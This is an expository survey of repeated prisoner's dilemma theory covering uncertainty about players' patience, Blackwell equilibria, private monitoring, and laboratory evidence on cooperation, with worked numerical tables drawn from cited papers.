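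Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2005), in *Voluntarily Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a society where people can leave their partners and start again with new ones. They find that a strategy everyone follows must include some rounds of trust-building to be stable, even if everyone is alike. However, any two new partners would prefer to skip the unpleasant first round. Ghosh and Ray (1996) showed how doubts about a partner's patience can give them a reason to keep it. In their model, as Hua and Watson summarise it, some people care only about the present. New partners start with little cooperation to screen these people out, and the slow start also deters patient people from cheating and leaving.

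### Waiting for the other to go first

A patient player would rather let the other take the risk of cooperating first. *Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Harrington and Zhao, 2012) illustrates this with two petrol stations on the same street. Each manager would like both to charge more, but neither knows whether the other is waiting for a signal or has never considered colluding. Going first is expensive. Harrington and Zhao cite a study of stations in Quebec, where a station could lose 35 to 50% of its sales for the day by charging two cents more per litre for a few hours.

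In this model, each player is either patient or cares only about the present, and both see every move. If a player who defects in the first round gets no second chance, patient players can cooperate at once, provided that their confidence in each other reaches the belief threshold. If a patient player who defected can still accept the other's invitation a round later, patient players in equilibrium choose at random in each round whether to offer cooperation first. They would do better to wait if patient rivals were certain to cooperate, since waiting brings 4 now and cooperation afterwards, but a sufficiently confident player would rather go first if patient rivals were certain to wait.

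The running example meets Harrington and Zhao's conditions, and their formulas give the following results for a δ of 0.9.

| Initial probability that the rival is patient | Chance that a patient player goes first in round 1 | Chance that two patient players never cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 35% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 22% | 20% |
| 12% | 7% | 67% |
| 10% or less | 0 | 100% |

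Each round in which both players defect lowers a patient player's estimate of the chance that the other is also patient. An estimate that starts at 50% falls to 39% after one such round and 31% after two, and approaches 10% without reaching it. There is always some chance that a patient player will cooperate first, but it shrinks so quickly that two patient players may defect forever.

The 10% floor comes from the risk of going first. A player who goes first cooperates alone in one round and cooperates again in the next, hoping the rival will respond. The player loses 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 if the rival is impatient and gains 17 if the rival is patient and was waiting. Going first is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that the rival is patient is above 1.9/18.9, or about 10%. If all patient players cooperated in the first round, that probability would need to be only 5.6%.

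A deadline would not make anyone start cooperating sooner. If all patient players were certain to cooperate in round 10, each would prefer to defect in round 9, because waiting one more round would not endanger cooperation.

Harrington and Zhao chose these equilibria because delay occurs in real markets and in experiments, and they point out that both players would do better by cooperating at once. The loss from waiting can be small. If the other player has a 50% chance of being patient, a patient player averages 1.81 per round in the waiting equilibrium and 1.95 if patient players cooperate immediately.

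Delay also matters less if a firm loses nothing by going first. This is the case when firms sell identical products at cost, because a firm that raises its price alone has no profit to lose. In the equilibria that Harrington and Zhao solve explicitly, the chance of going first then stays constant, and two patient firms are certain to collude eventually. Airlines avoided the risk of raising prices alone by announcing future increases that they could withdraw if their rivals did not follow.

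### Faking patience

Early cooperation is weak evidence of patience if a player can profit from it by cheating later. In *A Prisoners' Dilemma with Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Parilina and Tampieri, 2018), payoffs change between good and bad rounds, and the temptation to cheat is much larger in the bad ones. The table shows a player's payoffs in the paper's numerical example.

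| | Good round | Bad round |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 11.3 | 11 |
| Player defects alone | 12 | 16 |
| Player cooperates alone | 3 | 3 |
| Both defect | 5 | 10 |

After a good round, the next is also good 80% of the time, and after a bad round, the next is also bad 90% of the time. If the players know each other's δ, they can cooperate in good rounds when both have a δ of at least 0.12, and in all rounds when both have at least 0.71. Patient players have a δ of 0.9. Moderately patient players have a δ of 0.7, which is just too low for them to resist the temptation to defect in a bad round. Impatient players always defect.

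Suppose the first round is a good one and serves as a test that only patient players are meant to pass. If both players pass, they cooperate in all later rounds. Otherwise, both defect forever. A moderately patient player can also pass, by cooperating until the first bad round and then defecting to get 16. This gains about 9.2 in total if the rival is patient and loses 2 if not, so it is worthwhile when the probability that the rival is patient is above 18%. Patient players find the test worthwhile only if that probability is at least 6%, so the test works only when it is between 6% and 18%. Above 18%, moderately patient players pass as well, and the players in this model then cooperate only in good rounds.

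This is consistent with the earlier finding that a player who is more confident in the rival is more willing to cooperate. Greater confidence leads moderately patient players to imitate patient ones by cooperating in the first round, so cooperation reveals less about a player's patience. Parilina and Tampieri prove that, within each equilibrium of the one-round test, both patient and moderately patient players earn more when confidence is higher. In the running example, no such imitation occurs, because the δ that makes the initial sacrifice worthwhile is also enough for lasting cooperation. Imitation is worthwhile only if the later temptation is larger than the one in the test, as it is in a bad round or after a sudden rise in stakes.

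The harm from too much confidence also depends on two assumptions, that the test lasts one round and that players cooperate fully only if they are certain the rival is patient. Parilina and Tampieri relax the first by allowing a longer test. Everyone but the impatient cooperates in the first round, and only patient players cooperate in the second. With the payoffs above, this works only if patient players make up between 82 and 87% of those who aren't impatient. Below 82%, a patient player won't risk cooperating alone in a bad round. Above 87%, moderately patient players prefer to keep imitating patient ones in good rounds, so the players may have to wait for a bad round to tell each other apart. Starting from a good round, that takes five rounds on average. They all cooperate while they wait, so the delay affects their knowledge of each other more than their payoffs.

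### When nobody can be recognised

What players learn about a rival is useless if they can't recognise that rival later. In Ellison's model, the threat of spreading defection sustains cooperation in randomly matched groups, but he warned that it would fail if even one member were "crazy" and always defected. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove a much more general result. If a large anonymous group may contain members who always defect, the other members almost always defect too, whatever their δ and whatever they observe about past moves.

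The main assumption is that the number of committed defectors has a smooth distribution, which roughly means that n of them are about as likely as n + 1. A rational member assigns a probability to each possible number of committed defectors among the others. Let Δ be the largest change in the probability of any set of numbers when this distribution is shifted up by one. The distribution is smooth if Δ approaches 0 as the group grows. This holds, for example, if each member is a committed defector with the same fixed probability, independently of the others. It fails if the expected number of defectors stays the same as the group grows, or if everyone knows that the number is even.

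A rational member who starts to defect in every round affects the group as one more committed defector would. If the distribution is smooth, the others can't tell this from ordinary variation, so the member can expect almost the same payoff as a committed defector gets in equilibrium. In the running example, a defector earns at least 1 more than a cooperator in every round, on average over the random matches. If rational members cooperated often, they would earn much less than committed defectors and would do better to copy them.

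With the running example's payoffs, Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound implies that rational members of a large group can cooperate in at most a fraction 5Δ of the rounds. In the table, each member is assumed to have a 1% chance of being a committed defector.

| Members | Expected committed defectors | Highest possible rate of cooperation among the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 20% |
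| 100,000 | 1,000 | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2% |

The bound can therefore rule out most cooperation even when committed defectors are a small share of the group, but only if their number is large and uncertain. If a large group expects only one committed defector, Δ is about 0.37 and the bound rules out nothing in this game.

The result also applies to an industry in which some firms don't realise that the others are trying to collude, and produce their competitive output. If demand is linear and the distribution of such firms is smooth, total profits approach zero as the number of firms grows.

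Cooperation can survive committed defectors if the group can punish them without punishing everyone else as severely. In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (2023), Sugaya and Wolitzky show that patient members can cooperate if they see whom they face before they choose and everyone observes all past moves, because they can then defect against known defectors and cooperate with the rest. Recognizing defectors is not always enough. When members contribute to a public good that benefits everyone, a large group with committed free-riders can sustain cooperation with compulsory fines but not with voluntary payments to contributors, which still leave the free-riders better off than the average member.

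## Equilibria that do not depend on the exact discount factor

Grim trigger is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for any discount factors of at least 1/3, but tit-for-tat is one only when they are exactly 1/3. A player facing a tit-for-tat rival gains 1 by defecting and loses 3 in the next round, whatever has happened before. If the player's discount factor is above 1/3, the best choice is to cooperate in every round, even right after the rival has defected, so the threat to punish isn't credible. If it is below 1/3, the best choice is to defect in every round.

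Cavounidis and colleagues ask which equilibria are like grim trigger in this respect. They call a strategy profile a Blackwell equilibrium if it remains an equilibrium for all discount factors above some threshold, even if the players' discount factors differ. The name comes from David Blackwell, who in 1962 proposed a similar standard for the plans of a single decision-maker.

This standard suits players who know that the future matters to them but not exactly how much, for example because their δ depends on interest rates that a central bank has yet to set. It also suits groups whose members differ in patience, such as firms, parties and governments, because all sufficiently patient members agree that the group's strategy in a Blackwell equilibrium is the best plan.

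A Blackwell equilibrium requires each player to have one plan that suits every sufficiently high δ, whereas in Maor and Solan's model each player knows their own δ and can choose a different plan for each value. Players in that model also estimate how likely the rival is to be patient. In a Blackwell equilibrium they need no such probabilities, because it is common knowledge that everyone is patient enough.

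### Why players can rarely randomise

Suppose a player in a Blackwell equilibrium chooses at random between two actions after some history. Let d₀ be how much more the first action earns than the second in the current round, d₁ the expected difference in the next round, d₂ the difference in the round after that, and so on. The difference in total payoff is then

f(δ) = d₀ + d₁δ + d₂δ² + …

The numbers d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on depend on the players' strategies but not on δ. The player is willing to randomise only if both actions are equally good, so f(δ) must be 0. In a Blackwell equilibrium, this must hold for every δ above the threshold.

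A power series like this can be 0 at separate points, but it can be 0 throughout an interval only if all its coefficients are 0. If f is 0 throughout an interval, so are all its derivatives. Its Taylor series around a point near the lower end of the interval is then 0, which makes f 0 slightly below the interval too. Repeating this step extends the result down to δ = 0, where f equals d₀. So d₀ = 0, and the two actions must earn the same in the current round.

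Cavounidis and colleagues call this condition myopic indifference. It can also be called stage-game indifference, since the player must be indifferent even when only the current round counts. In the running example, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so d₀ is 1 and players can never randomise between the two in a Blackwell equilibrium.

The belief-free rules for private signals depend on the exact discount factor. With 10% errors and a punishment probability tuned to a δ of 0.9, the gain from defecting is f(δ) = 1 − 1.11δ, which is zero only at δ = 0.9.

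Players can still randomise between actions that earn them the same in the current round. They can play a mixed equilibrium of the stage game, where the actions they mix between meet this condition by definition. They can also mix between two such actions even if a third would earn more in that round, as long as later punishments deter the third.

### Milder punishments when actions are visible

When actions are visible, the folk theorem requires players to randomise only for punishments. In the following game from Cavounidis and colleagues, player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

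| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 2's harshest punishment for player 1 is to choose between left and right with equal probability, which holds player 1's payoff to 1/2. But right always earns player 2 more than left, so player 2 would have to be compensated later for choosing left. This compensation must make player 2 exactly indifferent between the two actions, and its size depends on the discount factor δ.

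Left and middle both give player 2 a payoff of zero, so player 2 is willing to choose left with probability 3/4 and middle with probability 1/4, as long as later play does not depend on which of the two was chosen. If player 2 chooses right, everyone sees it and can punish it.

| Player 2's punishment | Best payoff for player 1 | Possible in a Blackwell equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right, 1/2 each | 1/2 | No |
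| Left 3/4, middle 1/4 | 3/4 | Yes |
| Always right | 1 | Yes |

Player 1's ordinary minmax payoff is 1/2, but the lowest payoff player 1 can be held to in a Blackwell equilibrium is 3/4. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that the folk theorem needs no change other than replacing the ordinary minmax payoff with this higher one. If the players' payoffs can vary independently, sufficiently patient players can reach every feasible combination in which each gets more than their own higher minmax payoff. Friedman's equilibria, in which players punish by returning to a stage-game equilibrium, are all Blackwell equilibria, but Fudenberg and Maskin's often are not.

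The proof has to show that a punishment that works at one δ also works at every higher one. It uses the fact that, for a fixed sequence of payoffs, bounds on the average payoff from every round onward still hold when δ rises. For example, if these averages all lie between 2 and 3 at a δ of 0.9, they also do at any higher δ, because each average at the higher δ is a weighted average of the averages at 0.9 from that round and each later one. So if the agreed path is clearly better than punishment from every round onward, it stays better as δ rises.

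In the running example, nothing is lost, because plain defection already holds the rival to the minmax payoff of 1. Even lopsided agreements can be Blackwell equilibria. One example is the earlier agreement that lets A alone defect in every fourth round, backed by the threat of permanent defection. B is most tempted to defect in the third round, just before the round in which B gets 0. Even then, B keeps to the agreement whenever δ is at least about 0.61.

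### Announcing one's patience

Players can use the harsher punishments again if they know their own discount factor δ and can announce it to each other. Cavounidis and colleagues showed this in a 2022 version of their paper. In their model, players see a public random draw before each round and then announce their discount factors. The strategies must form an equilibrium for every combination of sufficiently high discount factors, but each player's plan may depend on their own discount factor. The standard folk theorem then holds, because the others can calculate a punisher's compensation from the announced δ.

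The difficulty is stopping players from lying about δ to get more compensation. Suppose a punisher gave up 1 in the last round of a punishment and so needs a reward worth 1/δ in the next round. The punisher can receive a bonus of 2/δ in that round and lose 1/δ² one round later, with both amounts calculated from the announced δ.

| | Announce 0.8 | Announce 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus, then charge one round later | 2.50, then 1.56 | 2.22, then 1.23 |
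| Value to a player with δ = 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Value to a player with δ = 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.11 |

Each player does best by telling the truth, and a truthful player gets exactly 1/δ. This works because 1/δ is a convex function of δ. Each announcement gives the player a payoff that is a straight line in their true δ, and this line touches the curve at the announced value and lies below it everywhere else. The full construction spreads the bonuses and charges over many rounds, so that each is small enough for the game's payoffs to cover. The 2022 paper leaves open whether players could reveal their patience through their moves instead of announcements.

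### Randomising to make signals more informative

When signals are noisy, randomising can also help to detect defections. Cavounidis and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are 1 lower than in the running example, so 1 has been added to the results below. Both players see a good signal with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.8 if one defects, and 0.1 if both defect. If the bad signal is treated as a complaint, the probability of a complaint is 0.1 after mutual cooperation and 0.2 after one defection, as before, and 0.9 after mutual defection.

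If the partners don't randomise and react only to the public signals, their payoffs can add up to at most 4, or 2 each, however patient they are. (The preprint gives the efficient payoffs as 1 each, but by its own table they are 2 each, or 3 in the running example. A payoff of 1 is the best equal payoff without randomising.)

Now suppose each partner secretly defects now and then. If both happen to defect in the same round, a complaint almost always follows. Defecting therefore raises the probability of a complaint by more than before, so a smaller punishment is enough to deter it. The table applies the earlier calculation to this case.

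| Chance that each partner cooperates | Complaint if a partner cooperates | Complaint if that partner defects | Required cost of a complaint | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.100 | 0.200 | 10.0 | 2.00 |
| 95% | 0.105 | 0.235 | 7.7 | 2.04 |
| 90% | 0.110 | 0.270 | 6.3 | 2.01 |
| 80% | 0.120 | 0.340 | 4.5 | 1.85 |

The best choice is to cooperate about 95% of the time. The occasional defections lower each partner's payoff by 0.15 per round, but milder punishments raise it by 0.19. The resulting payoff matches the paper's exact limit of (7 − √15)/3, or about 1.04 before adding 1.

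This small improvement depends on knowing δ exactly. The partners randomise only if each loses exactly 7.7 from a complaint, since they would always cooperate if they lost more and always defect if they lost less. Suppose they use a public draw to decide whether a complaint ends cooperation. The probability that it does must be 39% if δ is 0.95 and 31% if δ is 0.96. If they choose 39% but δ is 0.96, each loses 8.7 from a complaint and so prefers to cooperate for certain. But once neither partner defects, defections are again harder to detect, and the loss must be 10 to deter them when it is only about 9.7.

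Partners who don't randomise don't need such precision. For example, defecting for eleven rounds after every complaint and then returning to cooperation is an equilibrium at every δ from about 0.984 upward, and gives each partner an average payoff between 1.95 and 2. Punishing for slightly longer than necessary lowers their payoffs a little, but it gives each a strict incentive to cooperate, which remains when δ changes slightly.

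### What remains possible with public signals

Stage-game indifference is usually not enough when signals are noisy. In the game with left, middle and right, player 2 would rather choose right than punish player 1. If the players see only noisy public signals, later play must depend on those signals to deter player 2 from choosing right. But left and middle usually produce different signals too, so they lead to different later payoffs and player 2 is no longer indifferent between them. The power series argument requires left and middle to give equal expected payoffs in every later round, which would be a coincidence.

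Cavounidis and colleagues prove that for almost all payoffs and signal probabilities, players without a public random draw can randomise only when they are playing a stage-game equilibrium. A player's lowest possible payoff is then the smaller of their worst stage-game equilibrium payoff and the lowest payoff that the others can impose without randomising. In the example, both are 1 for player 1.

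A folk theorem still holds above this level, but it needs stronger versions of the earlier rank conditions. The signals must distinguish between the players' deviations from every combination of definite actions, because players can no longer randomise to make deviations easier to tell apart. There must also be some combination of actions from which any player who deviates alone makes a certain group of signals less likely. In the partnership, mutual cooperation meets this condition because a partner who deviates alone makes "no complaint" less likely.

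Fines for complaints that name a partner can sustain cooperation across a range of discount factors δ. Raising the fine from 10 to 11 makes each partner strictly prefer to cooperate and still costs honest partners nothing on average. Partners are willing to pay the higher fine whenever δ is at least 11/13, or about 0.85.

Players can again randomise to some extent if each player's action produces its own independent signal and they can use a public random draw. They can then blur the signals so that a punisher is equally likely to be rewarded after left and middle, but less likely after right. Left and middle then lead to the same later play, so the punisher is indifferent between them at every δ.

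### Random restarts

Researchers usually construct equilibria with noisy signals by promising future payoffs that are correct for only one discount factor δ. Cavounidis and colleagues extend these equilibria to all high δ in two steps.

The strategies make every deviation strictly unprofitable, except where players are indifferent between actions in the stage game and so can randomise. The equilibrium then survives small changes in the discount factor δ. For example, it might hold for any δ between 0.85 and 0.95.

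Second, they add the random restarts used in Sekiguchi's equilibria, which make very patient players act like less patient ones. If the players restart with probability p after each round, a player with discount factor δ has the same incentives as a player with discount factor δ(1 − p) in the original game. With p = 0.08, a δ of 0.924 acts like 0.85, and a δ just below 1 acts like 0.92. The equilibrium therefore works at every δ from about 0.924 upward. At a δ of about 0.978, it gives the same average payoffs as the original equilibrium does at 0.9.

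Restarts can extend a range of suitable discount factors up to 1, but they can't make Sekiguchi's equilibria independent of δ, because those require a single value at which his players are indifferent between their two plans. If restarts reduce the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.4, where the players are indifferent, the same restarts reduce 0.91 to about 0.404, where they no longer are.

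Without a public draw, players must create the randomness themselves. Cavounidis and colleagues have them hold test phases, in which everyone takes the actions that make certain signals most likely. The players pass if those signals appear often enough, and the result determines whether the game restarts. Players could manipulate such a test by deviating, so the game alternates between good phases, which everyone likes, and bad phases, which nobody likes. Everyone wants to pass because passing continues a good phase, while after a bad phase it restarts the game and gives players a new chance of a good one.

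Ordinary rounds must greatly outnumber test rounds. Otherwise, the tests would distort payoffs too much, and the prospect of a good phase would be too small a reward. The players treat the first round of every phase as one game, the second round as another, and so on, much like Ellison's rotation of separate games. Each test result applies to all of these games.

### Private signals and the collapse of cooperation

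Cavounidis and colleagues prove that permanent defection is the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome of the prisoner's dilemma when signals are private, the players' errors are independent, and every signal can occur after any action.

Suppose there were another outcome. Consider the first round in which some player, A, randomises or lets earlier signals influence the move. Before that round, both players' moves were fixed in advance. Since errors are independent, A's signals contain no information about what B has seen, so A expects the same behaviour from B whatever those signals were. If A cooperates after some signals and defects after others, both plans must therefore be equally good for A. This must be true at every high δ, so cooperating and defecting must also earn the same in that round, which is impossible in the prisoner's dilemma.

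No such round can exist, so both players follow a fixed sequence of moves. Since neither reacts to anything, each does best to defect in every round.

Matsushima's 1991 result required that players not randomise or use irrelevant information. Here they may do both, but neither helps them unless they know the discount factor δ. If they know δ, Matsushima's 2004 folk theorem applies under the same kind of monitoring.

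Cavounidis and colleagues call independent errors a special case, and leave open how much randomising matters under other kinds of private monitoring. If errors are sufficiently correlated, the players in Bhaskar and Obara's model can strictly prefer to punish after a bad signal. An equilibrium with these strict preferences may still hold if δ changes slightly, and random restarts might then extend it to all higher values of δ.

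### A game where cooperation survives private signals

The collapse depends on the game being a prisoner's dilemma, as well as on the signals. Cavounidis and colleagues illustrate this with the hawk–dove game, in which two players compete for a prize and each can be aggressive (hawk) or peaceful (dove). The table shows one player's payoffs.

| | Rival plays dove | Rival plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
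| Player plays dove | 4 | 1 |
| Player plays hawk | 5 | 0 |

A player does better by playing hawk against a dove and dove against a hawk. If the rival plays each with probability 1/2, both actions earn 2.5, so the players can randomise without being compensated later.

Each player gets a private signal of the rival's last move that is correct 90% of the time. In odd rounds, both play dove. In even rounds, a player who just played dove plays hawk after a hawk signal, and plays hawk with probability 4/9 after a dove signal; a player who just played hawk plays dove.

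If both players follow these rules, the chance that a player is a hawk in an even round is 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 1/2. The rival is then indifferent between the two actions, and so is willing to base the choice on a private signal. The indifference doesn't depend on δ, because play in the next odd round is the same whatever happens.

A player who deviates to hawk in an odd round gets 5 instead of 4. In the next round, the rival then plays hawk with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 4/9 = 17/18. The deviator's best reply is dove, which earns 17/18 × 1 + 1/18 × 4 = 7/6 instead of 2.5. The rules are therefore an equilibrium when

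4 + 2.5δ ≥ 5 + (7/6)δ, or δ ≥ 3/4.

(Both versions of the paper give 18/23 as the threshold, but their own payoffs lead to 18/24, which is 3/4.)

Very patient players average 3.25 under these rules. Repeating the stage game's symmetric equilibrium would give them 2.5, and taking turns as the hawk would give them 3. Private signals can therefore support cooperation without exact knowledge of δ if the stage game has a suitable point of indifference.

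### Approximate equilibria

Much of this fragility disappears if players ignore very small gains. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) studies strategies that remain approximate equilibria when players' time preferences differ slightly from what the model assumes. Stochastic games generalise repeated games by letting players' actions change the situation they face later.

Neyman gives the example of countries deciding how much to cut their emissions. Cuts are costly now but make a lasting deterioration of the climate less likely. Each country's best policy depends on what the others do, which in turn depends on how much they value the future. That is uncertain, and people within each country disagree about it.

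Neyman allows any time preferences in which no round has more weight than an earlier one. The distance between two such preferences is the largest difference between the weights they give to the same round. For example, a player with δ = 0.90 gives the first round 10% of the total weight, and a player with δ = 0.91 gives it 9%. The weights in later rounds differ by less, so the distance is 0.01. Any two players with δ of at least 0.99 are within 0.01 of each other, because neither gives any round more than 1% of the total weight.

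A game has robust equilibria in Neyman's sense if, for every tolerance, one strategy profile works for any sufficiently small group of similar preferences. A profile works if no player with preferences in the group can gain more than the tolerance by deviating, and each player's payoff varies by no more than the tolerance across the preferences in the group.

Neyman proves that this is possible whenever the game has what he calls uniform approximate equilibrium payoffs. Roughly, for every tolerance, such a game has a single strategy profile that is an approximate equilibrium with nearly constant payoffs in all sufficiently long versions of the game. All two-player stochastic games with finitely many states and actions meet this condition. Whether the same is true with more players is a well-known open problem.

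Players may need to remember more to play well under a range of time preferences. In some two-player zero-sum games, a player with known time preferences can play optimally using only the current round number and situation. A player who wants to do nearly as well under a range of preferences may also have to consider past payoffs. If the payoffs so far have been good under some of these preferences, the player can adjust later play to favour the others.

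These results do not conflict with those of Cavounidis and colleagues. In a Blackwell equilibrium, no player can gain anything by deviating, and Neyman describes exact optimality across different time preferences as "typically unattainable". Neyman's theorem also establishes that robust equilibria exist, not which payoffs they can reach. Existence is easy to show in an ordinary repeated game, because repeating a stage-game equilibrium works for any time preferences. The players in his model also see all past actions, so the theorem does not cover private signals.

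Players who follow the belief-free rules and ignore small gains from deviating can cooperate almost fully without knowing δ exactly, even though the only exact equilibrium that works for all high δ is permanent defection. Suppose 10% of private signals are wrong and both players follow the rules tuned to δ = 0.9. Each defection then changes a player's total payoff by 1 − δ/0.9, whatever else happens. At every δ from 0.89 upward, no deviation from the start of the game raises a player's average payoff by more than about 0.01, and each player averages between 2.85 and 2.88.

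This cooperation lasts only if players ignore such gains. A player with a δ of 0.91 could gain less than 0.001 per round by never punishing, but the rival would then lose nothing later by defecting and would gain 1 in every round.

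## Evidence from laboratory games and cartels

In most laboratory games, δ is the known probability that the game continues after each round. Kim (2017) points out in *Essays on Experimental and Behavioral Economics* that subjects' own impatience should not matter, because they usually receive all their earnings at the end of the session. Both players therefore have the same δ and know it, but neither knows whether the other will cooperate.

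In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed this remaining uncertainty by having subjects play against a computer that they knew followed grim trigger. Mutual cooperation gave each player 75 and mutual defection 30, while a lone defector got 120 and the cooperator 15. With these payoffs, the best plan is to cooperate in every round if δ is above 0.5 and to defect in every round if it is below. Against a human who is equally likely to follow grim trigger or always defect, the threshold would be 0.57.

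Among students, first-round cooperation rose from 10% at a δ of 0.1 to 76% at a δ of 0.7. Duffy and colleagues estimate that δ has a much weaker effect when subjects play each other, which suggests that doubts about the partner reduce its effect. But even against the computer, where subjects had no such doubts, only 1 to 3% of subjects in the three samples made the best choice in every round. Between 40 and 54% cooperated at least once after their own defection had made the computer defect forever, when cooperating could only lose them money.

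Many subjects also cooperated for a while and then defected in a round they guessed would be the last, although the chance of the game ending was the same after every round. Such defections became more common with experience. In a game between two people, a researcher could easily mistake one for distrust or an error, so older estimates of subjects' strategies may be less reliable than they seem.

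### Noisier public signals

In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) had 240 students at Ohio State University play a prisoner's dilemma with a δ of 0.9. After each round, both players saw the same noisy number, which averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had defected. Subjects learned their payoffs only after the whole game, so they couldn't use them to infer what the other player had done.

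The next table gives payoffs as a share of the gain from cooperation, where 0% is permanent mutual defection and 100% is permanent mutual cooperation. The middle column shows the highest payoff in any symmetric equilibrium based on the public signals.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Theoretical maximum | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (actions visible) | 100% | 85% |
| 1.4 | 95% | 77% |
| 5.7 | 49% | 70% |
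| 14.1 | 0% | 47% |
| No signal at all | 0% | 27% |
| Actions visible, new partner every round | 0% | 42% |

More noise lowered payoffs, as the theory predicts. With experience, subjects also moved toward the theory's predictions, cooperating more where an equilibrium allowed it and less where none did. But payoff levels didn't fit the theory. They were below the theoretical maximum when there was little noise and above it when there was a lot.

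Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that mistakes could explain both gaps. When players mostly cooperate in the best equilibrium, a mistaken defection sets off a punishment, but when the best equilibrium is mostly defection, mistakes can only add cooperation.

Without a signal, players can't detect defections, so fear of punishment can't explain why anyone cooperates. The 27% cooperation in that treatment must come from something else, such as kindness or confusion, and part of the cooperation at high noise levels probably does too. Aoyagi and Fréchette also chose a game whose payoffs favoured cooperation, and earlier research led them to expect a lot of it.

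Most subjects followed a simpler rule than grim trigger, cooperating if the latest number was high enough and defecting otherwise, whatever had happened before. They did this even when the standard deviation was 14.1 and the number contained too little information to support any cooperation in equilibrium.

There is less evidence on late detection. Aoyagi and Fréchette describe an experiment by Cason and Khan (1999), who compared immediate with delayed information about contributions to a public good and found no significant difference. But the games had a limited number of rounds, and the paper does not specify what subjects knew about their length, so the experiment is a weak test of the thresholds for late detection.

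### Moves that go wrong

A player can see a defection without knowing whether the other player meant it. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied this with 384 subjects at Harvard and a δ of 7/8. In most treatments, the computer reversed one move in eight. Subjects knew when it had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's move after any reversal, not the move their partner had chosen.

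A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained between 3 and 8. In the running example, a firm that cooperates gives up 1 and its rival gains 3, so the benefit-to-cost ratio is 3. In the table, "lenient" is the share of subjects who kept cooperating right after their partner's first defection, and "forgiving" is the share who returned to cooperation after punishing.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Error rate | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in all rounds | Lenient | Forgiving |
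|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 54% | 32% | at most 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 75% | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 79% | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 76% | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 87% | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 83% | 78% | 42% | 19% |

Cooperation was clearly lowest at a ratio of 1.5, where permanent defection is the only equilibrium. At the higher ratios, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones, and the successful strategies were lenient. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to the entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's replication database.

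Many subjects were more lenient than an equilibrium would allow. One of the most common strategies at ratios of 2.5 and 4 was to punish only after two defections in a row. This was not an equilibrium in any treatment, because a rival can exploit it by defecting every other round. Few subjects seem to have tried defecting that way.

Subjects often said afterwards that they had taken a first defection for an error. Those who did so in the first round were probably too generous. If 76% of partners mean to cooperate and one move in eight goes wrong, only 31% of first-round defections are errors. After a long spell of cooperation, when perhaps 95% of partners mean to continue, 73% of defections are errors.

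Leniency can still be sensible when the defection was probably deliberate, because a patient player risks little by cooperating once more. In the running example without errors, a player with δ = 7/8 should cooperate if there is at least a 7% chance that the rival is cooperative. So we can't tell from lenient moves alone whether a subject trusts the partner's intentions or doubts them but thinks the gamble worthwhile.

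Kindness seems to matter less. Fudenberg and colleagues also had subjects divide money with a stranger who had no say in the split. They conclude that when selfish players have strong reasons to cooperate, kindness does little to explain who cooperates.

### Signals that only one player sees

In theory, cooperation seems hardest to sustain when signals are private. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested this with 206 subjects at New York University and a δ of 0.9. One group saw their partner's moves. The other two groups saw signals of the moves, each wrong 10% of the time. Both players saw both signals in the public treatment, and each saw only the signal about the partner in the private treatment. Expected payoffs were the same in all three groups.

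| | Actions visible | Public signals | Private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a good signal | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

The first two rows cover the last four games of each session. Subjects with private signals cooperated as much as those who saw every move. They adapted by using more complex strategies. Almost none of them followed plain grim trigger, but about a tenth followed a version triggered only by three bad rounds in a row. About a fifth kept a running score of good and bad signals and cooperated as long as it was not negative.

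Differences between people may also have made cooperation easier than the theory suggests. In the argument against grim trigger, a player is certain the rival cooperated in the first round and so dismisses a bad signal as an error. In the experiment, only 61% of partners cooperated in the first round, so when a player saw a bad first signal, the partner had in fact defected about 85% of the time. Aoyagi and colleagues point out that a mix of cooperators and defectors can have the same effect as the initial random choice in Sekiguchi's model.

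In the belief-free equilibria, players must retaliate more often when signals are noisier, to keep their rival indifferent. *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama, 2019) tested this prediction with 224 students in Tokyo. The game continued after each round with probability 29/30, and private signals were correct either 90% or 70% of the time. Each player got 60 points for mutual cooperation and 15 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 70 and the cooperator 5.

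| | 90% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 85% | 60% |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 92% | 73% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 56% | 44% |
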